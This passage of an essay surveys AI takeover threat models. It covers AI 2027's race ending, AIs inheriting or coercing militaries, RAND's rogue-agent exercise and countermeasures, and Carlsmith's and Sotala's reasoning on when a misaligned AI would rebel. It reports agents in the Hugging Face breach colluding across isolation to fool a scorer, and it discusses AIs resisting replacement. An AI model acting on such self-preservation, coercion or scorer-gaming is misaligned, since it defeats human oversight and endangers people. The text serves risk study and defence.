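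People in the two scenarios also fail to notice different things. Critch and Tsimerman's humans know from the first day who claims to govern them, and many die resisting. Their political defeat can fairly be dated to the end of the war, as the Inca's can to the end of the siege of Cusco. The survivors no longer have the power to investigate what the AIs are doing, so they don't notice when the AIs stop needing workers. In AI 2027's race ending, people know that they are obsolete but not that they have lost control of the government.

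Keeping people comfortable helps the rulers in both stories. In one, it keeps people granting permission for more factories, and in the other, it prevents a second war. It probably takes a very small share of a robot economy's output, but it is useful to the rulers only while people can still cause trouble. After that, people stay comfortable only if the rulers want them to.

### Why a secure ruler would kill

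In both stories, the AIs kill people after learning to manage without them. Their independence doesn't fully explain the killing. It removes a reason to keep people alive, but AIs that are already safe still need a reason to kill them.

Critch and Tsimerman do give their AIs a motive. The AIs began by running companies, and they want material and fuel for the next generation of machines. This is Soares's resource argument, but the story doesn't explain why an AI that learned to want survival by imitating people would have learned none of their kinder feelings.

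The same paper has a story in which nobody needs a motive. Robots gain legal rights, outnumber people and outbid them, solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most humans starve. The story works because the people are poor and the machines compete with them for land, so it doesn't easily apply to a ruler that has been keeping its subjects in luxury.

Consensus-1 kills people because they are in its way. It has little reason to fear them, since it has no rival and gets permission for almost anything it asks. It also gains very little by killing them. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Earth could be preserved if it were special to Agent-4, and the material could come from Mercury and the asteroids instead. Agent-5 is patient because, according to another footnote, starting to colonise space a few years late loses only a tiny fraction of what it could ever reach,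 while a rash move might lose everything.

By the same arithmetic, sparing humanity would also lose the AI very little. But waiting makes the AI safer, whereas sparing people gets it nothing it wants. The killing therefore follows only if the AI gives human lives no weight at all, which AI 2027 simply assumes in describing Agent-4's goals. Its authors say they are very unsure what goals such a system would have. Lifland recalls giving their specific guess a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

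The ending doesn't quite fit the assumption either. The AI stores the brain scans for study or possible revival. To satisfy some of its drives, it also breeds human-like creatures, related to us roughly as corgis are to wolves, who sit in offices and approve of its work. An AI with those tastes wants altered people rather than being indifferent to them, which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about an AI that alters the things it is fond of.

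The slowdown ending provides a better test, because DeepCent-2 is much the same kind of AI. It regards the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle and would happily betray them. Yet it gives up any say over Earth without much argument, because Safer-4 wants people to live and is strong enough to bargain for them. In AI 2027, then, an indifferent AI doesn't value the planet very highly, and people die in the race ending because nobody with any power wants them alive.

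Several competing AIs might restrain each other. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, presented Lifland with an argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. If AIs expect better AIs to replace them, they have a reason to respect the property of obsolete humans, because they may become obsolete themselves. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so AIs would eventually stop being replaced by better ones. The argument also offers little protection against a single ruler like Consensus-1, which has no rival and can presumably decide what succeeds it.

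Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 per cent, and he recalls that many of his co-authors put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. He thinks an AI could keep people alive with few resources, for example by moving them all to Antarctica. He is much surer about the loss of control, which he still places at the end of 2027 in the story. If Consensus-1 had left people alone in mid-2030, the race ending would still count as a defeat in AI 2027. Presidents would keep signing what the AI put in front of them, and most people would still think the safety problem had been solved.

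## A seizure of military power: must armies be beaten?

The AIs in *AI 2027* take over the world without defeating an army. Two governments fill their armed forces with robots to keep up with each other, and the AIs in charge of the robots turn out to be hostile.

Armed force matters so much in these stories because other kinds of authority depend on it. Voters, judges and regulators can restrain an AI only if somebody enforces their decisions, and ultimately that means police and soldiers. An AI that controlled the soldiers could ignore everyone else. Writers on AI risk call this control hard power, and many of them treat its loss as the point at which humans have lost. Several authors think an AI could inherit the world's armies without first having to beat them.

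### Inheriting an army

In her Planned Obsolescence essay on whether a company could overpower nations, Ajeya Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend entirely on AI, because only AI can protect it from other AI-run militaries. Companies will probably train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training could easily reward them for undermining human control. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might work together against both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*.

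Cotra thinks the situation would be precarious even if the AIs did what their makers wanted. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could become an enormous lead in ability, and the army and police might have to rely on one company's AI. If that AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, Cotra says, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

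Ryan Greenblatt describes several routes to takeover in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over* (2025). Some require an AI far more capable than humans, which might invent overwhelming weapons or persuade people to act wildly against their own interests, though he isn't sure such persuasion is possible. In two others, people build the AI's army for it.

He calls one of these "humans give the AIs everything they need" and thinks it may be the most plausible. The AIs do nothing aggressive for years. They cure diseases and expand industry, and people congratulate themselves on having avoided misalignment, until AIs run the armies entirely and humans are an obstacle. In the other, a sudden robot coup, America and China cheerfully build vast robot armies to compete with each other, and then the robots take power. Wiblin suggested that the AIs might not even need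 to kill anyone by then, since resistance would be pointless, and Greenblatt agreed that this was possible.

Governments would presumably want an off switch for such an army. Greenblatt points out that the switch would have to work at a distance, using a signal the AI couldn't block, and withstand tampering by a very clever AI. He finds this an awkward combination. Armies also have reason to dislike remote switches because an enemy would try to use them.

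Greenblatt also thinks the coup could happen while the robot army still seems weaker than the human one, because the AIs would be better coordinated and could disrupt the human response. If he is right, having mostly human soldiers isn't enough to keep a government safe.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Soldiers supply force, but they can also decline to use it. Torges (2026) builds an argument on this in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for Forethought, the group that published the report on AI-enabled coups. An army turns a general order, such as taking an island, into thousands of small ones, such as steering a ship to a certain place. This works because people at each level obey the level above. But they can also question an order that makes no sense where they are, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. As a result, the damage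 from a corrupt or mad commander doesn't automatically spread to everyone below.

Automation removes the people who might hesitate to carry out an order, one level of command at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that would replace human wingmen, flying alongside a crewed aircraft and taking orders from its pilot. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad objective and directs the others. In principle, this could continue until one person commands a fully automated force. A foreign hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned system would then need to capture only that one point of control. Torges adds that the danger rises well before this extreme, because it depends on how few points control a decisive share of the force.

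Pizarro's hold on the Inca army was weaker than this, because Atahualpa's generals could still disobey. An automated army might have no such generals.

Torges doesn't think anyone would choose this arrangement for its own sake. Militaries want systems that don't tire or freeze, and once a rival has automated, they can be forced to do the same. He would borrow three safeguards from nuclear weapons control: authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force can be reached from any one point, and putting a check on the people at the top. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their own control, but they often resist the check on themselves.

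This is mildly reassuring about misaligned AI, because it means generals already want many of the relevant defences. A president planning a coup would probably face weaker defences. But Cotra's remark about training weakens the case for dividing up the force. If ten separate fleets all run AIs from much the same training process, they may all fail in the same way, so splitting them up gives less protection than it seems to.

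### Two million troops and 750 bases

OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which made this dispute more urgent. Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the breach felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer who works at the research organisation GovAI, takes such incidents seriously in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* but doubts that they are early steps towards the military overthrow of governments. He cites Khursheed's August 2026 LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of the view he rejects.

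On his account, an AI would have to want hard power, be physically able to defeat or deter militaries, and face humans careless enough to let it. He assumes the first condition for the sake of argument. The AI could then seize existing arsenals, build its own, get militaries to stand down, or combine these approaches.

Most of Steckler's evidence is about how hard it would be to seize arsenals. The United States has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories. Its forces have thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People work this equipment, guards and locks protect it, and most of it has no connection to the internet. When Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says AI agents could have disabled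 almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

An AI could therefore take over the US military only after the military had replaced much of what it owns with machines that mostly don't exist yet. Steckler thinks this would take a very long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete. The nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. He adds in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), that the Army needed twelve years to change its fitness test.

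Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he argues that it would have to overcome all of them, and that this "compounding unlikelihood" makes the worst scenarios improbable by default. The process would also take years, during which people would become more alert to the danger. He would rather AI safety advocates concentrate on nearer risks, such as poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces. Many of the solutions are the same, and officials are less likely to dismiss them.

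### Do the obstacles multiply?

Multiplying probabilities is right for steps an AI must take one after another, but wrong for routes it can choose between. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of Steckler's three approaches needs five steps and each step has an even chance of success. Any one approach then works about 3 per cent of the time. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 9 per cent, which is three times as high but still low.

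The approaches are not really independent. They share some steps, such as coordinating without anyone noticing, so an AI that fails at these steps fails at all of them. A botched attempt at one approach would also put people on guard against the rest. But partial success at one approach can help with another. An AI that had seized a tenth of an arsenal couldn't beat the other nine tenths, but it might be able to threaten a government into standing them down.

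The list of approaches may also be too short. RAND, the American policy research organisation, raises the possibility that a single software update could make millions of capable civilian robots serve a hostile AI. These robots would fight poorly compared with a tank regiment, but they wouldn't have to pass through military procurement. RAND thinks that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

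A bigger problem for Steckler is that the barriers he describes tend to fall together. His Carnegie paper sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds, including technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, industry and oversight, and finds that a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of them. Suppose again that each of the eight has an even chance of falling. If they are independent, all eight fall in one case in 256. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a major war, and that each barrier has a 90 per cent chance of falling in wartime and a 40 per cent chance otherwise. Each still has an even chance overall, but all eight now fall in almost 9 per cent of cases, more than twenty times as often.

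That is only the chance of a thoroughly automated military, and a takeover needs more. Steckler also says that war wouldn't remove every barrier. Nobody yet makes the substitutes for Chinese components that mass production of autonomous drones would need, and a war might end before the factories were ready. An AI trying to build its own arsenal would face the same shortages. Steckler may well still be right that takeover is unlikely, but the number of obstacles isn't enough to show it.

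People have failed to remove the barriers Steckler describes, but in Cotra's and Greenblatt's stories huge numbers of AIs are working on them. Greenblatt says that a big source of disagreement is how much cognitive labour helps with a takeover. Better designs and faster paperwork would probably shorten a procurement programme a great deal, but they would do less to relieve a shortage of motors.

### What militaries have adopted so far

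American forces have adopted AI much faster for desk work than in machines. The targeting system Maven, built by Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Steckler reports that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. Steckler notes that the bombing brought little strategic success.

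Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned vehicles a year, but nearly all the aerial ones depend on the skill of a human pilot. A Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance module for $300, and AI navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, but these drones still need someone to fly them. The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. In one test, US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees.

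The bureaucracy has become less of an obstacle. According to War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, the Pentagon spent 18 months removing barriers to AI that its own rules had created. But without more trained staff and infrastructure, adoption may stay confined to a handful of offices. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that competition for speed would eventually push humans out of the loop, but that this would take decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the general idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

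For now the evidence about weapons clearly favours Steckler, but the evidence about targeting is less reassuring. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds, and no staff could examine each as carefully as it once examined a hundred. The helicopters Steckler commanded were safe from hackers, but helicopter crews are sent out on the basis of somebody's picture of the battlefield. An AI that produced that picture could mislead an army without controlling a single weapon. It still wouldn't control the army, because soldiers would probably notice if they were being sent against their own parliament.

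Slow adoption today doesn't settle what happens after twenty years of integration. In the cavalry example, horses stayed in service for decades after they had stopped affecting who would win. The test is whether the part of the force that people still operate could defeat the part they don't. It could lose that ability while the military still had plenty of old equipment.

Delay also doesn't reliably bring the growing alertness that Steckler expects. In Greenblatt's quiet story, people become less worried every year because everything is going well. Delay helps more against an AI that has reason to move early. Greenblatt lists three such reasons: it may fear that other AIs will get ahead of it, expect people to organise a serious response, or simply be impatient. Slow procurement could force such an AI to act while its opponents still had two million human soldiers. Both sides of this argument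 have reason to support Steckler's recommendations, which are to modernise the Pentagon's testing and oversight of AI rather than remove them, and to keep meaningful human authority over the use of force.

### Obedience without a battle

The size of the US military suggests that an AI would struggle to capture it, but is poor evidence that the military would fight, because armies obey governments. A presidential order to stand down would reach all 750 bases, including those with no computer worth hacking, and the discipline that protects the equipment from outsiders would make troops more likely to obey. Steckler describes an AI that threatens, extorts or cajoles leaders into giving the order, or that controls something so dangerous, such as the nuclear arsenal, that fighting back looks too risky.

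This approach matters most to whether a human defeat must be decisive, because it leaves every army intact, much as Atahualpa's capture did.

Nuclear weapons are a useful test, since states have tried to coerce each other with them for decades. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests argue that even a state far ahead in AI couldn't fully impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate after a first strike. In their view, the outcome depends less on who is stronger than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side will risk nuclear war to protect what it cares about. The United States is fifteen times as wealthy as Russia and still can't get everything it wants from Russia. They say AI might help find hidden weapons, but nobody can rehearse a real first strike, so an attacker would rarely be confident enough to try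 one.

Their argument is about states, and it changes when one side is an AI. Russia's nuclear weapons stop others from dictating to Russia, but they don't let Russia govern America. Similarly, an AI with nuclear weapons could probably get people to leave it alone, but it would find it much harder to make them pass laws or staff factories, because blackmail works better for preventing a few specific acts than for running a country.

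For some AIs, being left alone would be enough. If an AI can expand its own industry, it grows stronger every year that nobody attacks it. A promise not to interfere might then be worth more to it than a surrender, even though people would give up very little at first.

How believable the threat is depends on what the AI still needs. An AI that relies on human workers for its electricity and chips would be threatening to destroy its own supplies, and a resolute government might refuse to give in. An AI with its own power stations and robots, well away from the cities, could carry out the threat and survive. The human counter-threat has a similar weakness, because a government can't easily bomb data centres on its own territory or cut off systems that its hospitals and air defences rely on.

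If Cotra is right about dependence, the AI might not need a weapon. It could threaten to stop defending a country against other countries' AIs. This would be more like a labor strike than an attack, and the government would find it very hard to resist because its soldiers would be as helpless as everyone else. The coercion would also be partly a bargain, since the AI would be offering something the country badly wanted.

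Officers might still refuse an order to stand down if they decided that a government acting under threat had no right to give it, and a few units with their own weapons and fuel could attack anyway. This freedom to refuse, which Torges values as protection against a corrupt commander, also protects against a frightened one, but using it could be disastrous if the threat were real. A more automated army would obey more completely, which would make control of it more valuable to extort from a president.

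### An army that stays in its barracks

Suppose the leaders of the major powers accepted such terms. Soldiers would keep their ranks, pay and weapons, and would still train, guard borders and help after floods. A few areas would be off limits, and staff colleges would quietly remove plans for certain operations. Most of the lower ranks might never learn why, because their leaders would want to prevent panic and mutiny.

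Citizens would see even less. Parliaments would still argue about taxes and schools, and elections would still change which parties controlled them. A bill to limit data centres would fail, and ministers would cite security reasons they couldn't discuss. A few dozen people would know the AI was hostile, unlike the officials in *AI 2027*, and they would have to lie about it for the rest of their careers.

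This is hard to count as a defeat by Karnofsky's Cold Takes definition, since nobody has died or been enslaved, although one could say that the AI has forcibly contained the armies. By Greenblatt's definition, the answer depends on whether an army that is afraid to fight still counts as power. It probably still gives the government some power, because the obedience lasts only as long as the threat does. If engineers found a way to run the country without the AI, or to make its weapons useless, the government could immediately withdraw its promise and would have troops to send, much as Manco Inca did when he turned on the Spaniards.

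That option would weaken with time. Crews would retire, and a government forbidden to plan for war with the AI would have little reason to train new ones to fight it. Spare parts would increasingly come from automated factories. After twenty years, all the regiments might still exist but be unable to fight for more than a few days without the AI's help.

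## RAND's robot insurgency exercise: attacks by rogue AI short of takeover

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise in which American officials and analysts advise the president during an attack by rogue AI agents. The agents don't govern anyone or ask to. Humans still control the presidency, the cabinet and the army, but the country can no longer trust the machines it depends on.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, each with different players. Despite the exercise's name, the agents also get into power and water systems.

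### A two-hour crisis

Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot across groups. One of the twelve players in the third group came from government, while all eleven in the fourth did.

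In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks abroad. The players must decide whom to hold responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against a state suspected of the attack.

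The second turn takes place a week later, after the government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They are weakening economies and armies, and nobody knows why, because the agents don't communicate.

In every run, the players wanted to disconnect infected machines and essential infrastructure, but they doubted the government could do it. Private companies own and run many of these systems, some of the robots come from foreign manufacturers, and the players had no list of what was most at risk. Once they knew they were facing rogue AI, every group wanted to fight back but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

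Every group also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China, ideally set up before any crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks this coordination would depend on. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible if rogue agents had spread this far.

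### Why it mattered who did it

The first turn gives no information about the culprit, so every group spent time guessing. The players thought that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act quickly to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

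The designers partly created the attribution problem by withholding the answer, but the players also gave reasons to expect it in real life. Most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies. The government can see little of what an AI agent does unless the owners of the affected networks share their data. Even after investigators establish that an AI was involved, they need to find out whose it was and whether anyone meant it to attack.

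The greatest danger in the first turn is arguably that each government wrongly blames the other for the attack. The attack has killed 26 people, but a war over Taiwan could kill vastly more. Rogue agents could therefore cause a catastrophe by accident, without being strong enough to defeat either country.

The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attacks. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. All of them are defensive, and none would remove AI agents that had already spread around the world.

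### What four runs can show

Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to explore a problem whose parts nobody understands well yet. They wanted to learn what information officials would seek and which capabilities and plans they would wish they had. A game is a reasonable method for this. Four groups with quite different backgrounds all got stuck on the question of who was responsible and found that they had no plan, which is decent evidence about how an American government would spend the first days of such a crisis.

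The groups' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experiments would be. All the groups worked from the same briefing and discussed courses of action that the organisers had drafted, so some of their agreement may come from these shared materials. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

The exercise doesn't measure how likely such an attack is. Smith and colleagues focused on loss of control because the risk could be very large, though they said it was unclear what form it would take. The players judged the agents almost impossible to remove, but only after learning from the script that the agents were everywhere, so their pessimism is also limited as evidence. The game ends when the players have given their advice, so it doesn't test whether the advice would work.

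The attack is also far larger in scale than any cyberattack so far. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this. A real incident might therefore begin with something much less dramatic than deaths in Los Angeles, and it might not be obvious that the principals should meet at all. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

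### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the exercise, took up the question its players couldn't answer. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat to the US government and to people everywhere. He examines three actions the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

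One option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody can say how well this would work without trying it, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The harm to people is more certain, since the pulse could cripple power grids, and other nuclear states would probably mistake the detonations for a first strike and might retaliate. If the AI had protected robots or stored backups, it could survive, and people would have destroyed equipment they needed to fight it.

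Another option is to shut down the internet, but Vermeer finds that it has no central switch. A shutdown would require controlling numerous organisations at once, many of them outside the United States, and it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole network in time. Partial measures might slow the AI's spread, but a capable AI might find other ways to communicate. Meanwhile, finance, public safety, industry and armed forces would suffer. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

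The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control may be too constrained to beat an unconstrained opponent, but loosening that control might create a second rogue AI. The hunter's owners could at least give it entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI would probably have to scavenge for computing power.

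Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. His finding doesn't cover measures that are more local or need cooperation, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he deliberately left out. He expects these measures to do less harm where people can identify the targets. But they depend on agreements between governments and companies, which would take too long to negotiate from scratch during an attack.

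### If nobody can afford to remove it

If people consider these options and decide to leave the AI where it is, it has won its survival and can go on doing anything they would rather tolerate than take the trouble to stop, but it has no authority over them. The Inca state at Vilcabamba was in a similar position. It survived for 35 years without ruling Peru, since Spain often found it easier to negotiate than to send an army into the mountains.

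How much damage an AI can do without being removed depends on how much removal would cost and how likely it is to work. Suppose removing the AI would cost the world a year's economic output, and the AI does damage worth 2 per cent of output every year. If removal is certain to work, it pays for itself after 50 years. If it has only a one in four chance of working, the expected saving falls to half a per cent a year and breaking even takes 200 years, so a government that considered only money would probably tolerate the AI.

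Now suppose people build the backups that RAND's players asked for, so that shutting everything down costs only a tenth of a year's output. With the same one in four chance, removal pays for itself in 20 years. The backups greatly reduce what the AI can do before people decide to get rid of it, even though they don't harm it directly. They also make a threat to shut down the network more credible.

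The calculation leaves out deaths and, more dangerously, assumes that the AI's behaviour stays the same. An AI that only wants to be left alone may look much the same for years as one that is building up strength for a later war. RAND's players didn't know what the agents wanted, but taking over factories is a bad sign, because factories could help the agents manage without people. Vermeer's AI can already do so. In a long shutdown, people could outlast an AI that still relies on human technicians and power stations, though with terrible losses. If the AI doesn't rely on them, the shutdown might hurt only people.

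So a stalemate can last or lead eventually to defeat, depending on which side gains more from the passing of time. While it lasts, it isn't a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, since people still hold most of the power. But they can no longer rely on their own infrastructure, and they can't restore it without sacrifices they are unwilling to make.

If people used one of the ruinous options and it worked, no AI would be left to rule anybody. But tens of millions of people could still die, which is why Sotala's term "major strategic advantage" covers an AI that can do such harm without being able to win.

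### Acting on a one in ten chance

RAND's scenario gives the agents no motive. If they were planning to take over the world, they seem to have attacked too early, while the government could still meet to plan a response. An AI that can't expect to take over needs another reason to attack, and much of the older literature doesn't discuss one.

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* attributes this gap to the assumption that takeover is easy. Bostrom imagined an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the silliness of the example instructive, because the plan makes sense only if takeover requires almost no sacrifice. As a counterexample, he describes a person who wants to spend the coming week with their family and also to make one paperclip. If taking over the world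 meant a month away from home, that person could easily prefer to stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

Control of the world may also be worth less to an AI than it seems, if the AI has to damage the world in fighting for it or share it with other AIs that helped. Similarly, someone might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not want it if they could only get it by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

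Carlsmith later compared such an AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and even if she does, she will spend the rest of her life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how much she likes her current job. Most people in her position would presumably stay honest, and by the same reasoning a fairly weak AI with tolerable prospects might well decide not to go rogue.

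Sotala's conclusion is less comforting because he considers what an AI risks by waiting. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is poor.

In an invented example, an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over if it acts now, but only a 2 per cent chance after a stronger rival arrives next year. The AI values victory at 100. The table shows the expected value of trying, first with failure worth 0 and then with failure worth −10 because the AI especially dislikes it.

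| What the AI does | Chance of success | Expected value if failure is worth 0 | Expected value if failure is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries now | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Waits, then tries | 2% | 2 | −7.8 |

If these are its only choices, the AI should act now in both cases. It expects to lose nine times out of ten, but its chance of success will never be better.

But the AI also has Carlsmith's other option, to keep working and never try. If failure is worth 0 to the AI, it will behave as long as continuing to work is worth more than 10, a tenth of the value of victory. If failure is worth −10, continuing to work only has to be worth more than 1. The AI's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects to happen to it if it behaves. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month with a model that has different aims may value that future at close to zero, and then even a 1 or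 2 per cent chance of victory could be worth taking.

Sotala also points out that an AI that turns on its developers may not be trying to rule. It may only want enough independence to act freely and to resist a stronger AI's takeover. Suppose that holding out, safe but not in charge, is worth 60 to the AI in the example, and that it has an even chance of succeeding. The attempt is then worth 30, three times as much as trying to take over the world. Such an AI would be aiming for the stalemate described above. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* contains a similar story, in which an AI decides that designing its successor is too risky, because the successor might not share its goals, and flees to secure its existence.

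All this applies only to an AI whose chances of success are getting worse. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, officials trust Agent-5 more every month, so it has good reason to wait. Even an AI about to become obsolete can wait if it expects later models to share its goals. Premature attacks are most likely where several developers are building AIs with different aims and each AI knows its time is limited.

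### Many weak attempts

An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success will probably fail, but if ten such AIs each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Sotala worries about a world with many such AIs, in which various desperate ones do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

The attempts wouldn't really be independent, though, because people would learn from the first one. If it fails and the resulting alarm cuts every later AI's chance of success to 2 per cent, the overall chance of a takeover drops to about 25 per cent. Some of the later AIs might then decide not to try. An early, clumsy attack could therefore protect people from a better one, but only if they recognise that an AI is behind it, which RAND's players could not do during the first turn.

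A failed attack can also help the next AI. Sotala notes that a catastrophe may weaken institutions and make countries less able to cooperate. Suppose the first failure raises every later AI's chance of success to 15 per cent because governments are exhausted and blame one another. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is then about 79 per cent. Whether a defeated revolt leaves humanity safer depends a good deal on how much of government and industry survives, and on whether people learn the right lesson.

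### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could fool it. An agent can try to fool a scorer without seeking power, so the breach is not evidence that these agents sought it.

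It isn't good evidence that future agents will lack one, either. The investigation mostly covered a single week and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and those tools were often unreliable. Cotra, who treats the breach as a serious warning, writes that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to follow a long-term plan, but thinks they easily could have.

The agents' situation fits Carlsmith's framework rather well. Those that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible to complete as instructed, because of a mistake in the test. They were certain to fail if they worked honestly, so if they wanted to pass, they had almost nothing to gain by behaving well.

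## A bargain between humans and AI: gains without a war

An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has little to lose by rebelling, but people could give it something to lose. War destroys things that both sides want, so a government and an AI with opposed aims might both do better by agreeing to divide those things. Political scientists have long studied when hostile states can reach such deals, and a few philosophers and lawyers now apply their models to AI.

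### Why a deal can beat a war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. Two sides want to divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, minus whatever the war destroys. Each side can work out what fighting is worth to it on average, and it gains from any larger peaceful share.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI and humans are contesting a pot worth 1, that the AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and that war would inflict losses of 0.1 on the AI and 0.2 on humans. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to humans. The AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5, and humans prefer any deal that gives it less than 0.8, so both gain from any division in between. The range is 0.3 wide because the two sides' losses from war add up to 0.3. In Goldstein's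 version, war instead destroys a proportion of the pot, whoever wins. If each side has an even chance and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6.

This reasoning doesn't require the two sides to share any values, so it might apply to misaligned AI. But it shows only that a deal exists, not how much each side would get. A deal could give the AI a share of 0.51 or 0.79 and avoid war either way.

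Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, including groups of AIs that act together. He says bargaining models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.999 and would lose 0.001 of what is at stake by fighting. It would refuse any share below 0.998. A deal would still be possible, but humans would get at most 0.002.

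### A promise the AI can't make

Now suppose that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.95 if people leave it alone.

| | AI's chance of winning is 0.6 | AI's chance of winning is 0.95 |
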